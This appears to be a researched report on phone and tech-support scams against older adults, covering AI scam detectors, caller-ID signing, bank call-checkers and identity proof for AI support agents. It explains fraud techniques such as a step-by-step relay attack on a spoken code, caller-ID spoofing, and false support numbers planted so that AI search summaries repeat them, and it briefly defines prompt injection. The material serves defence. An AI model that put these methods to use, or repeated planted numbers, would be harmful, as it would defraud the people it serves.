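| GPT-4o | 76% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| GLM4 | 70% | 83% | 100% | 96% |
| Doubao-Pro | 94% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 70% | 85% | 100% | 92% |

The models caught nearly every scam, but most of them raised many false alarms on the invented calls. Giving them the option to wait reduced the false alarms but made them miss a few real scams. When models read whole transcripts after the call, 95% to 100% of their alarms on the invented calls were correct, but they caught only 72% to 96% of the real scams. The difference probably arises because a model that judges every turn has many chances to flag fraud, rightly or wrongly.

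Two of the calls show the trade-off. In one, an airline agent was helping a customer change a flight, and the model called it fraud at the 15th turn because the agent mentioned a payment. When it had the option to wait, it correctly judged the call safe at the end. In the other, a man posing as a police officer talked about credit card fraud. The model raised the alarm at the sixth turn when it had to decide. When it could wait, it raised the alarm at the tenth, after he asked for the victim's identity card details. A scammer could steal from the victim during those four extra turns.

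The percentages look better than they would in daily life, because about half of the test calls were scams. Judging by its results, GLM4 wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless real calls and 41% of the harmless invented ones. The table below assumes that someone gets 500 calls a year from unfamiliar numbers, that five of them are scams, and that the model catches all five.

| If harmless calls resemble | False alarms in a year | Share of alarms that are correct |
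|---|---|---|
| The real recordings | 20 | 20% |
| The invented calls | about 200 | 2% |

Twenty false alarms a year is tolerable, but people who get two hundred will switch the software off or learn to ignore it. Genuine support calls are probably more like the invented calls, because an honest technician also talks about payments, passwords and remote access.

Shen and colleagues tested transcripts, not people, so their study doesn't show whether a frightened person would hang up on seeing the warning. Today's models are several generations newer and should make fewer mistakes, but no model can prevent the false alarms that come from a lack of information. After six turns, a real bank's fraud department and a fake one may have said exactly the same things.

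The other drawback is the loss of privacy. The researchers imagine a detector that runs on the user's phone, but companies run models like GPT-4 on their own servers, so using one would mean sending the company the text of every call. Google's scam detection for its Pixel phones, which appeared in 2025, uses a smaller model on the phone itself. Google left it off by default and made it play a beep so that the other person knows software is monitoring the call. This seems like the right design, although few of the people who would benefit most will probably turn it on.

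### Bank apps on a shared screen

Screen sharing while a customer uses a bank account is a much better trigger for a warning than anything the caller says. Many honest calls involve a request for a password or a payment, but very few involve a stranger watching the customer use a bank account.

Android lets an app mark its window as private, so that it appears as a black rectangle on a shared screen. Banks can use this to stop a scammer from reading balances, but it also stops a daughter from helping her father pay a bill from another city. A warning is more flexible. In 2025 Google began testing one in Britain that appears when someone opens a participating bank's app while sharing their screen with a caller who is not in their contacts. A daughter saved in her father's contacts wouldn't trigger it. When the warning appears, the customer has to wait 30 seconds before continuing, and can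 end both the call and the screen sharing with a single button.

The warning doesn't require a transcript of the conversation, so it has little effect on privacy. The pause matters because the scam depends on keeping the victim busy, and half a minute with nothing to do gives them a chance to think.

Its main weakness is that it protects phones, while the classic refund trick happens on a computer. Polly Fehler's caller was controlling her laptop, and a bank's website can't detect what else is running on a customer's computer as easily as a phone's operating system can detect what is running on the phone. The warning also doesn't help once the victim is moving money without sharing a screen, as in the later stages of a "phantom hacker" scam, when only the bank is well placed to step in.

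### Delays and a second person

Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026) describes how a bank stopped one of these scams. Jane Isay, a retired book editor who was then 81, called a number after a pop-up and a voice from her computer told her that her account was in trouble. The man who answered said thieves were about to take $35,000, and that she should withdraw it for safekeeping and not call the bank. The first branch she went to didn't have enough cash, so she went to a second, where the head teller had already been alerted. The teller asked whether Isay's phone was still on. It was, because the man wanted to direct her. The teller then wrote her a note saying that she was being scammed and that the bank had called the police. The teller later told Isay that two other people had been caught in the same scam that day, and that one had lost her life savings.

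Writing the warning down was clever because the scammer was listening and would have countered anything the teller said aloud. Asking questions alone works less well because scammers coach victims on what to say, as Fehler's caller did.

A delay doesn't depend on the customer's answers. Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) suggests that people decide in advance to wait a day and get a second opinion before any transfer above a set amount, say $5,000. This rule would have covered Isay's withdrawal and Fehler's wire. The intended victim in Poway, California, became suspicious during such a delay, while he waited for a courier. The rule would be a nuisance when buying a car from a private seller, but most people rarely make a payment that large in a hurry.

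Waiting also helps because money is hard to recover once it is sent. The FTC describes an older adult who wired $49,500 in December 2024 after a fake Microsoft pop-up, reported it quickly, and had the full amount frozen at the receiving bank. That is unusual, since the FBI's freezes cover only a tiny share of older adults' losses.

Brokerage firms ask customers to name a trusted contact, someone the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. Naming one is free, and the contact breaks the secrecy the scam relies on. US rules also let these firms hold a suspicious withdrawal by a customer aged 65 or over for 15 business days, and longer in some cases.

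The obvious danger is choosing the wrong contact. In September, police arrested a man in Hialeah, Florida, for allegedly taking $86,000 from the accounts of his parents, aged 90 and 88 (Ramos, 2026, *Older Adults in the U.S. Fell Victim to $3 Billion*). A daughter noticed the missing money when she went with them to the bank. A firm avoids most of this risk if it can alert a contact without giving that person any power over the account, and naming two contacts would reduce the risk further.

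### Does teaching people help?

The Chicago experiment found that believers knew less about scams. Teaching them more might have helped, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because people who follow the news about scams may be more careful anyway.

Experiments that give people a warning are better evidence. In the 2024 test of AI callers by Figueiredo and colleagues, a prior warning about phone criminals more than halved the share of participants who gave away confidential information. But that warning was specific and came shortly before the calls, and lessons in everyday life have to last longer. In 2022 Jeremy Burke and three co-authors reported online experiments in which short lessons made American adults less likely to fall for fraudulent investment offers. The effect faded over the following months, though a reminder helped to preserve it. The participants were adults of all ages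 and the experiments didn't test tech support scams, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a lesson would protect an 80-year-old who sees a scam pop-up.

Repeating a few simple rules would probably help protect older adults. The FTC warns that a government agency will never tell people to move money to protect it or ask them to keep a conversation secret. These two rules are particularly useful because people can apply them without judging whether the caller sounds genuine. A bank could print both on its withdrawal slips, where people would see them before taking out money.

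### Protection and independence

Some older people find all this patronising, and they have a point. Older adults report losing money to fraud less often than younger adults, and most people in the Chicago experiment either ignored the fake agency or were sceptical of it. Adults are also entitled to spend their money foolishly, and a bank that delays a 70-year-old's payment because of her age treats her with suspicion for using her own money.

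Screening individuals instead of age groups doesn't solve the problem, because the available tests are too crude. Leguizamon and colleagues' scale put 96 of 304 people in its highest-risk group, and 12 of them later reported fraud. A bank that restricted all 96 would restrict 84 people who reported no fraud.

Heavy-handed protection can also backfire. Yu and colleagues note that some victims hide a fraud because they fear they would lose their independence if they admitted it. If families respond to a reported scam by taking over the victim's bank account, fewer people will report scams, and the next loss may go unnoticed for longer.

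The usual reply is that a victim acting on a criminal's lies isn't exercising much independence either, and that losing a life's savings restricts someone's choices far more than a day's delay does. This is convincing for short delays, which leave the final decision with the customer, but much less so for refusing a payment outright or giving a relative control over the account.

Most of the conflict disappears if the protection responds to the situation or if the customer chooses it in advance. A warning about a shared screen applies equally to a customer of 30 and one of 80. A $5,000 waiting rule that a customer sets for herself is her own decision, and it still holds when a stranger on the phone is telling her to hurry. The FTC's *Pass It On* campaign takes a similar approach to education by asking older adults to share what they know about scams with friends and family, so they take part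 as advisers as well as people at risk.

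## Does caller ID prove who is calling?

Caller ID does not prove who is calling, because a caller with the right software can display almost any number. US phone companies now sign many calls to vouch for the number, but only about half of calls arrive with a signature, and many scam calls have one too. Customers get much better evidence by calling the company themselves on a number they already have.

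Caller ID spoofing means displaying a phone number that the caller has no right to use. It matters less in support scams than in some other phone frauds because the victim usually places the call, so there is no incoming number to fake. Few people know Microsoft's number, so a cold caller gains little by displaying it. Spoofing is most useful to the second impostor in a "phantom hacker" scam, who can make the number on the back of the victim's bank card appear on the victim's phone.

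### How faking a number became easy

In the 1980s, phone companies became able to send the caller's number along with the call, according to the *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks. The caller's phone company normally supplied the number and knew which line the call came from, so most people couldn't fake it. To show a name as well, the recipient's phone company looked up the number in a database. Those databases still supply most of the names people see, and phone companies have told the FCC that the databases are full of errors.

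With internet calling, the caller's own software can fill in the number that caller ID shows, much as someone posting a letter writes the return address. For years, the companies that carried the call passed that number on. They couldn't reject every number that differed from the caller's own line, because a business with hundreds of lines, for example, may have an honest reason to show its main number on all its calls.

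A US law passed in 2009 forbids sending misleading caller ID to defraud someone, but it does little to deter a caller in another country.

### How a phone company signs a call

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards that lets the caller's phone company put a digital signature on the number. Suppose a bank phones a customer about a blocked card:

1. The bank's phone company makes a short record containing the bank's number, the customer's number, the time, and a grade (A, B or C) for how much it knows about the caller.
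2. It signs the record with its secret key and attaches it to the call, with a link to the matching public key.
3. Any companies in between pass the record along unchanged.
4. The customer's phone company uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that the record matches the call. A criminal can't copy the signature onto another call, because the time and the customer's number would be wrong.
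5. The customer's phone may show a tick while it rings, or only afterwards in the call list. Some phones show nothing.

Customers rely on their own phone company to check the call, and that company relies on the one that signed it. The STI Governance Authority, an industry body, sets the rules for which companies can get the certificates needed to sign calls.

The grade matters more than the signature. The table combines definitions from the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) with figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures cover calls that reached hundreds of phone companies using its products.

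| Grade | What the signing company asserts | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows its customer and has checked the customer's right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows its customer but has not checked the right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It usually has no relationship with the caller and is only passing the call on | 8.0% | 7.8% |

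Now suppose a scammer in an overseas call centre sets the software to display the same bank's number. The scammer's phone company passes the call to an American company that acts as a gateway. The gateway doesn't know who the caller is, so it signs the call with a C. The customer's phone company will confirm that the signature is valid, but the signature shows only which company brought the call into the country.

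The customer's phone company might block the call or label it as spam, but it can't do that based on the C alone, because about 92% of C calls in the TransNexus data are not robocalls. So the phone may well ring and show the bank's real number without a tick. About two thirds of all calls arrive without an A, so a missing tick is normal and hardly anyone would notice it.

### Valid signatures on dishonest calls

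Even an A means only that the caller's phone company says the caller has the right to use the number. A criminal who rents a number from an internet calling company has that right, so the company can honestly give the call an A. The tick then appears beside a fake support desk's number.

Criminals can also get valid numbers with a SIM box, a device that holds many ordinary SIM cards and relays calls from abroad as local mobile calls. TNS, a company that analyses phone traffic, cites SIM boxes as one reason trust in A grades is declining.

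The FCC has tried to control who hands out phone numbers. An order it adopted in late 2025 requires every internet calling company with direct access to US numbers to certify that it follows the robocall rules, even if it got access before the requirement existed. In November 2026 the FCC barred three Chinese carriers from direct access (Fox Business, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). These measures should make it harder to get numbers in bulk, but a support scammer may need only a few and can rent them from a company still in good standing.

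Some phone companies also give an A to calls that don't deserve one. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI imitation of then-President Joe Biden's voice. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, and certain large carriers did so for about 8%. Those grades were all wrong, because nobody has the right to use an invalid number.

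The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. The association doesn't report the A's separately, though only those were false, since a B doesn't certify the caller's right to use the number. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, put the share of illegal calls with an A at 48%.

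That is compatible with the TransNexus finding that only 1.6% of A calls are robocalls, because A calls are so common. Multiplying the shares in the table suggests that about 39% of the robocalls with a known grade had an A. A call with a tick is therefore somewhat less likely to be a robocall, but a large share of robocalls still have one. None of these figures is specific to support scams, and robocall counts probably miss scammers in call centres who dial one victim at a time.

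A few companies seem to be responsible for most illegal calls. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. The FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database lists more than 11,000 companies. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies on that list.

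Removing a few dozen carriers could therefore help a great deal, but it rarely happens. The FCC reported in May 2026 that the Governance Authority had never, on its own initiative, permanently withdrawn a company's permission to sign calls, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. The Governance Authority's own *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) describes a review that identified 52 companies for possible removal and removed only a few. One difficulty was that a company whose listing lapses may have another, perhaps under an affiliate's name. Phone companies also earn money from the calls they carry, so they have a reason not to examine them too closely.

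### Signatures that get lost

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks. If a call crosses even one older link, the signature is normally lost, and the customer's phone company receives the number without it. Suppose one link in ten is old and a call crosses four links. The chance that the signature survives is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls in the TransNexus data arrived signed, up from 43.5% in November 2025 and the highest share the company had seen. (The three grades in the table add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.) TNS found that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

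Some phone companies may be dropping call signatures on purpose. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* raises the suspicion, without confirming it, that some companies route calls over older links so that nobody can trace the calls back to them. This would be easy to do.

The FCC has proposed giving operators of older networks two years to move to internet technology or adopt another way of authenticating calls, according to Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. AT&T objects that the industry is already replacing those networks and shouldn't have to build something new for them, as Dreid (2026) reports in *AT&T Says Robocall Call ID Fixes Must Focus On IP Networks*. AT&T has a point if the replacement is quick, but if it takes another decade, criminals will be able to keep using links that don't authenticate calls to disguise who is calling.

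### Branded calling

Even when a number is signed, the customer still has to work out whose it is. Branded calling adds the company's name to the screen, and sometimes its logo and the reason for the call. One version, Rich Call Data, puts these details in the signed record, so nobody can alter them on the way.

The industry standard for Rich Call Data makes the caller's phone company responsible for checking the details. Several firms, including Numeracle, TransUnion and Hiya, sell branded calling services, and some also vet their customers. There is no public register for confirming that a caller really is a given bank, so the reliability of the name on the screen depends on checks by a company that is paid to display it.

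Businesses want branded calling because as many as 88% of their calls go unanswered, according to TransUnion. In a TNS survey, 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name. A logo raised that to 76%, and a reason for the call to 78%. Both firms sell branded calling, and people may not act as they say they would in a survey. But if the figures are even roughly right, a criminal who got a false name through the checks would benefit as much as a real bank. A false name would probably also do more harm than a false number, since most customers recognise their bank's name but not its number.

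This is why TNS urged the FCC to fix the A grades before using them to decide when a name should appear, which seems the right order. If done well, branded calling could still help honest companies that use AI support agents, because it checks the company placing the call, whether a person or a machine is speaking.

### What regulators require

The FCC requires phone companies to sign calls on their internet-based networks, with some exemptions, and to check the signatures on calls they deliver. They must also take effective measures to stop their own customers from making illegal calls. The rules don't require them to show the person being called a tick or a verified name.

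In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to send a verified caller name whenever they pass an A-level attestation to a customer's phone. It worries that people might otherwise take a tick as a guarantee that the call is not a scam. The FCC still described the rule as a proposal in May 2026.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has relied on blocking calls, and in February 2024 it decided not to introduce call signing for the time being. Its rules require phone companies to block calls with invalid numbers, and its guidance tells them to block most calls that come from abroad but display a British landline number. This stops the overseas scammer in the example above without call signing, because a call from a British bank's number should rarely arrive from abroad. It doesn't stop a scammer who rents a British number. Calls that display British mobile numbers are harder to block because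 customers on holiday make genuine calls from abroad, and Ofcom was still consulting on them in 2025.

The FCC has proposed a similar ban on calls from abroad that display US numbers. The ban would also burden honest companies with overseas call centres, which often want to show their American number.

### False support numbers

Spoofing changes the caller ID a phone displays but doesn't affect where outgoing calls go. When a customer places the call, whether they reach the real company depends on where they found the number.

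In June 2025 the security firm Malwarebytes described scam search adverts for support lines that led to the genuine websites of companies including Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Bank of America. The links carried extra text that the site's own search page then displayed, so the company's real page, with the correct address at the top of the browser, showed visitors a message to call the scammers' number. The usual advice, to check that an advert leads to the company's real website, would not have exposed these scams.

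AI systems that answer questions from web pages can also give out a false number if criminals have posted it beside the company's name in enough places, such as reviews, forums and neglected websites. In August 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that a Las Vegas businessman had searched for a cruise line's customer service number and called the one in Google's AI-generated summary. The person who answered knew plausible details about the company's shuttle service, and the man gave his card details. He discovered the fraud when he saw the charges.

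It is hard to say how often this happens, because victims may not remember or report where they found a number. Someone reading search results can see that a number comes from an unfamiliar website, but an AI summary may present the same number as fact. The risk is probably greatest with companies that offer little or no telephone support, since the only "support numbers" online may be false.

### Calling back on a known number

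The safest number to call is one the company gave the customer before any problem arose, such as the number on the back of a bank card, on an old bill the customer has already paid, or in the paperwork that came with a device. A scammer can't change a number that was printed before the scam began.

The customer has to call the number on their card, not just compare it with the one on the screen. Someone who sees that the numbers match and stays on the line has confirmed only that the caller knows the bank's number. An honest caller loses little if the customer hangs up and calls back, although the customer may have to wait in a queue and explain the problem again.

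A phone number on a new bill can't be trusted, because the bill may be a fake subscription renewal. The customer needs a number from something they had before the suspicious message arrived.

Calling back can also fail if the scammer still has access to the customer's devices or phone line. Someone with remote access to a computer can change the web page where the customer looks up the number, and malicious apps on a phone can redirect its calls. On some older landlines, a caller who doesn't hang up can briefly hold the line open and pretend to answer the next call. Anyone who has already let a stranger into a device should call from a different phone, using a number printed on paper or on a bank card.

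## How can an AI support agent prove which company it works for?

An AI support agent can't prove which company it works for by anything it says on the phone, because a criminal can say the same words. The best proof available today is a message in the company's own app that names the agent and the action the agent is asking the customer to approve. Customers who start the conversation inside the app get similar assurance. Engineers are also designing signed credentials for AI agents, but these mostly let one computer check another, and little of this work helps customers on a phone call.

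### The caller to beat

Any method has to work against an impostor who speaks fluently, knows the customer's personal details, makes the company's real number appear on caller ID, and has an accomplice on the phone to the real company. Criminals could do all of this without AI in 2020.

Krebs on Security (2020) describes a scam against "Mitch", a Californian who had worked in online security for several years. On 17 April a woman phoned him, apparently from the number on the back of his debit card, to warn him of fraud on his account. He logged in during the call and found real unauthorised charges, including two $800 cash withdrawals in Florida. She didn't ask for any personal details, which he took as a good sign. Mitch and his bank later concluded that the criminals had copied his card and PIN and made the charges themselves, which is how they knew about them.

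The next day he got another call that felt wrong. He put the caller on hold, phoned his bank on a different phone, and asked whether the bank was already speaking to him on the other line. The employee found an active call with Mitch, but the criminals had phoned the bank and were posing as him. Mitch went back to the original caller and read out a code that the bank had just texted him. On Monday he found a $9,800 wire transfer, which the bank reversed.

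Mitch called the bank himself, but only to check the stranger's call. If he had hung up on the stranger and stayed on the line with the bank employee, the fraud would probably have failed. Less experienced people will make the same mistake, so a good proof of identity has to work even when they do.

A conversational agent could presumably hold both conversations at once, which would save the criminal an accomplice.

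### Facts and passwords

Genuine support staff often try to prove who they are by quoting something from the customer's file. When the Saturday caller asked Mitch for his address, he told her to say it instead, and she read out the address of the house he grew up in, apparently from public records. A better-prepared caller would have had the current one. Scammers can also get more sensitive details, such as recent payments, from stolen cards and leaked databases, so knowing them doesn't prove that a caller works for the company.

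A secret word is somewhat better. Some families agree on one so that they can test a caller who sounds like a relative. A company could similarly let each customer choose a word that its agents must say at the start of a call. The word wouldn't be in any public record, but every agent who makes calls would need access to it, and a criminal could learn it by fooling just one of them.

Phones could also exchange the secret without anyone saying it. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) hides authentication messages in the call's audio, so it needs no internet connection. It authenticated callers more than 99.2% of the time on clean audio and over 95% with common kinds of distortion. The check took 63 seconds on average, which is long enough for a scammer to frighten someone into believing them. It also relies on secrets that pairs of trusted contacts share in advance, which suits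 relatives, but a company would need a separate secret for every customer.

### A relay attack on a spoken code

In a relay attack, criminals pass answers between a customer and a company. Suppose Ruth has agreed with her bank that its agents will always say the word "marigold". One criminal phones Ruth while another phones the bank.

1. The caller tells Ruth that he works for the bank, and she asks for the word.
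2. His accomplice, posing as Ruth, asks the bank's agent for the word.
3. The agent wants proof that this is Ruth, so the bank texts her a one-time code.
4. The caller asks Ruth to read out the code. The text really did come from her bank, so she does.
5. The accomplice repeats the code to the agent, who accepts it and says "marigold".
6. The caller says "marigold" to Ruth.

Ruth has now heard the correct word and the bank has received the correct code, so the accomplice can ask for a wire transfer. If the bank texts another code, Ruth will probably read that out too.

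Changing the word every day wouldn't help, because the criminals need it for only a few seconds. The bank could refuse to say the word to anyone who phones in, which would stop this version of the attack. It would not have stopped the attack on Mitch, where the criminals only needed the bank to send him a text to read out. An AI agent might follow this rule more consistently than a tired employee, or a persistent caller might talk it into breaking the rule.

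### What the customer's screen has to show

Mitch could not tell what the texted code was for. The person who called him said it would confirm his identity, but the bank used it to accept a caller who then ordered the wire. OneSpan's *What Banks Can Do to Protect Against the Krebs-reported Vishing Scam* recommends tying each code to the details of one transaction, which is called dynamic linking. OneSpan sells authentication products, but its diagnosis fits the facts.

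Now suppose Ruth's bank sends the confirmation through its app instead of by text. The message reads: "Someone phoned us at 10:04 and gave your name. Our AI assistant Sam needs your approval to send $9,800 to an account ending 4417. We have not called you today." The criminal can still invent a reason for Ruth to tap "approve", but he can't alter the message, because it goes from the bank to her phone without passing through either call.

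The company's name is easiest to prove, since the app connects only to the company's own servers. The agent's name is weaker evidence than it seems, because the accomplice hears it at the start of his call and can pass it on. The name becomes useful when the message also states who phoned whom. Ruth knows that somebody called her, so "we have not called you" exposes the caller as an impostor.

The line showing the requested action matters most. Even if Ruth misses everything else, she will see a payment of $9,800 when she was expecting an identity check. The bank should take this line from the instruction it is about to carry out, never from the agent's description of it, in case someone has misled the agent.

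A confirmation without these details could have made things worse for Mitch. When he asked whether the bank was on the phone with him, the true answer was yes. An app that counted every call linked to his account and displayed only "You're on a call with us" would have falsely reassured him, as the employee did.

The confirmation can't help a customer who already believes the payment is legitimate. The victim of a "phantom hacker" scam wants to move her money to a "safe" account, so an accurate description of the transfer will not surprise her. The company can add a warning at that point. Monzo, an app-based British bank, tells customers that it will never ask them to send money to a holding account.

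Companies also have to use confirmations sparingly. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that people who get too many approval requests start tapping "allow" without reading. A support agent that asks for approval just to look up opening hours makes its customers more likely to approve a wire transfer without checking it.

### Banks that confirm their calls

Several banks already have a simpler version of this. *New Nationwide call checker tool*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, compares five of these tools, and Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes a sixth that works through Android phones.

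| Provider | What the customer does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | Opens "call checker" in the app | The app shows the name of the staff member on the call, or a message that there is no call |
| Barclays | Asks the caller to send a notification | A notification appears in the Barclays app |
| Monzo | Opens the app | The app shows whether Monzo is on the phone to the customer |
| Starling | Opens the app | The app shows whether Starling is calling now, has called recently or has never called |
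| Revolut | Opens the app during any call | The app detects the call and shows whether it is with a Revolut agent |
| Android, with participating banks | Nothing | The phone asks the bank's app about the call, and hangs up if the app can't confirm it |

In early 2026 Monzo told Which? that customers had reported more than 18,000 attempted frauds through its tool since its launch in 2023. That is consistent with the rate of about 700 a month given by the Android Developers Blog (2024). So people do use the tool, and some of them must have kept their savings as a result. But the reports come only from customers who thought to check, many of whom were probably suspicious already, so the figures can't show how many victims never opened the app.

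Starling reduces that problem by showing its message on the payment screen as well as the home screen, according to Finextra's *Starling Bank bids to curtail bank impersonation scams*. A customer about to send money sees "We aren't calling you" without having to look for it. Revolut (2026) also detects calls made through other apps, such as messaging services.

The Android tool requires the least effort from the customer, but it targets calls that fake a bank's number. A criminal who calls from an ordinary mobile and merely claims to be from the bank would probably not trigger it.

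Each tool also needs to tell customers what to do when it can't complete a check. Monzo's app can't check a call while the phone is offline, so it tells customers not to speak to anyone claiming to be from Monzo until they have reconnected. Scammers will blame a fault in the app when it shows that their call isn't from Monzo, and Monzo advises customers to hang up on anyone who does this.

All of these companies are banks or payment firms, but the caller in a tech support scam usually claims to be from Microsoft or a similar company. A "You're not on a call with us" message doesn't help someone who never thought they were talking to their bank. The tools are most useful later, when the second impostor calls claiming to be from the bank's fraud department. To cover the first call, technology companies would have to build the same tools into their own accounts and devices.

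### Starting from the app

When a customer logs in to the company's app and taps "help", the app has already checked that it is connected to the company, and the login has identified the customer. This mutual authentication happens before the conversation starts, so the customer doesn't have to verify that whoever answers, human or AI, works for the company. A criminal who wanted to relay the conversation would first have to break into the app or the account.

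Revolut now makes most of its calls to personal customers this way. It authenticates the customer before the conversation starts, and its rule is "if it's not in the app, it's not us". Monzo still uses ordinary phone calls but arranges each one in the app's chat first, so an unexpected call can't be from Monzo.

There is little evidence of how much fraud this prevents. Finextra's *Revolut takes on impersonation scams with in-app calls* reports that impersonation scams against Revolut's customers were at their lowest level in nearly two years, but Revolut gave that figure when it launched the calls, so the calls can't have caused the improvement.

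This is probably the best arrangement for AI support agents. Most of them already work in a chat window, and a company that moves its voice agent there too can tell customers to ignore any other call claiming to be from it. The company would lose some customers who won't install an app for a firm they contact once a year. Scammers would also imitate the app. The fake warnings that start many support scams already copy the look of Windows, and a fake help button is no harder to make, so customers would need to open the app themselves and never follow a link to it.

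### When the criminal controls the screen

All of these checks depend on the customer seeing what the company sent. A scammer with remote access can cover the message, explain it away while moving the mouse, or approve it himself.

Malwarebytes' *New Android malware lets criminals use your bank card in real time* describes a case in which criminals used malware to take control of a victim's phone, open the victim's real banking app and arrange a loan in the victim's name. Group-IB, the security firm that investigated, found that a phone call stayed active for the whole session, so the criminals could direct the victim at every step. Any confirmation an app sent to that phone would also have reached the criminals.

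A call to the bank from a compromised phone may not reach the bank, because malware can redirect it. Frank on Fraud's *You Dialed Your Bank, But A Scammer Answered* describes one such program, FakeCall.

The check therefore has to happen on a device the caller has never accessed. If the caller is working on Ruth's laptop, the confirmation should go to her phone. If the caller has had access to her phone, she needs a landline, a relative's phone or a visit to a branch. A company that offers remote repairs knows which device its agent is connected to, so it can automatically send the confirmation to a different one. If the customer has only one device, the agent shouldn't ask the customer to approve anything valuable during the session.

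Apps can also detect remote access software. According to Which?, Santander's app responds by blurring sensitive information and blocking banking actions. That would annoy a customer whose honest technician is fixing the phone, but the customer can do their banking afterwards.

### Credentials for AI agents

Companies running AI agents face a similar problem inside their own systems. When an agent requests Ruth's records from a database, the database must verify which agent sent the request and whether that agent may see them. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that agents have no biometrics to check and that standards bodies mostly treat them as "workloads", meaning running programs, instead of as users.

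Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how such a system could work using existing standards. Their employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. Applied to Ruth's bank, the design would work roughly like this:

- **Issue.** The bank's own identity system issues the credential, after checking evidence such as where the agent is running and whether anyone has tampered with its software. The credential ties a secret key to a unique identifier, which looks like a web address and begins with the name of the domain that vouches for the agent.
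- **Whom it acts for.** When the agent requests access to Ruth's records, it presents a digital pass that identifies the agent in one field and Ruth in another. The bank's logs can then distinguish what the agent did on Ruth's behalf from what Ruth did herself.
- **Revocation.** Credentials expire quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. The bank's systems can also alert each other to a problem, and any system that receives an alert has to cut off access without undue delay.

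The language model inside the agent never receives the credentials, so prompt injection can't make it reveal them. Prompt injection is text planted where an AI system will read it, written to make the system follow an outsider's instructions.

The design does reach the customer when a request needs Ruth's explicit approval, because the bank can then send a notification to her phone. She has to approve through the bank's authorisation system, so typing "yes" to the agent is not enough. This is close to the confirmation that would have exposed the relay attack. Kasselman and colleagues note that the existing standard covers approval at the start of a task and may need more work before it suits approvals partway through, which is when a support agent would usually want them.

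Little of this helps a person on the phone. The bank's database can verify that it is dealing with the bank's agent, but Ruth hears only a voice. Kasselman and colleagues list the user among those who should be able to authenticate an agent, but they leave that task, in a parenthesis, to the operating system or platform. *AI Identity* describes a similar limit between computers. When a request passes through several systems, one common method of authentication verifies only the nearest one and doesn't identify the original sender. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find each other across companies, has each agent publish a file with its name, address and skills. Other programs can read that file, but Ruth has no way to read it when she answers her landline.

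The standards bodies have also put other problems first. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on a possible NIST project about agents used within businesses. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, still invites feedback on what the project should cover. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.)

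NIST acknowledges that agents are harder to identify when consumers are involved, but it describes the difficulty a company has in telling whether it is dealing with a customer or the customer's software. The FIDO Alliance (2026), which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is also working on customers' agents, with a new group for those that shop and pay for their users. Ruth instead needs a company's agent to prove its identity to her.

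The OpenID Foundation, whose standards underlie many "sign in with" buttons, has a community group on AI identity. The foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reviews existing tools and sets an agenda for those still needed. The group won't write formal standards itself, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID forms group to address silos between AI and identity communities*, but it sent NIST advice on agent security in March 2026. The most concrete progress is at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. By September 2026, one of its working groups had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Such drafts can still change a great deal.

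### Putting a credential on a phone call

A customer also has little reason to trust a credential that a company issues to its own agent unless someone independent has checked the company. *Verifiable Voice Protocol* (Hardman, 2026) proposes a way to send both the agent's credential and evidence of that check with a phone call. Hardman works for Provenant, which develops this technology.

Under the proposal, the bank assembles a file of signed evidence in advance, covering its legal identity, its right to use its phone number and brand, and any permission it has given a call centre or an AI to handle its calls. Each call then carries a short signed record, much like the one in STIR/SHAKEN, that points to this file and expires within a minute. The caller who phones Ruth in the relay attack has no permission from her bank, so he can't produce a valid record. If the bank stops using a call centre,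 it can revoke the permission, and phone companies that check for revocations will stop accepting it.

A company can also send the record to someone who calls it, to prove its identity. This is particularly useful against tech support scams, because the victim usually places the call. Someone who dialled the number on a scam pop-up would receive no proof that they had reached Microsoft. But until most companies take part, callers would also receive no proof when they reached a legitimate business, such as their dentist, and would learn to ignore the missing proof.

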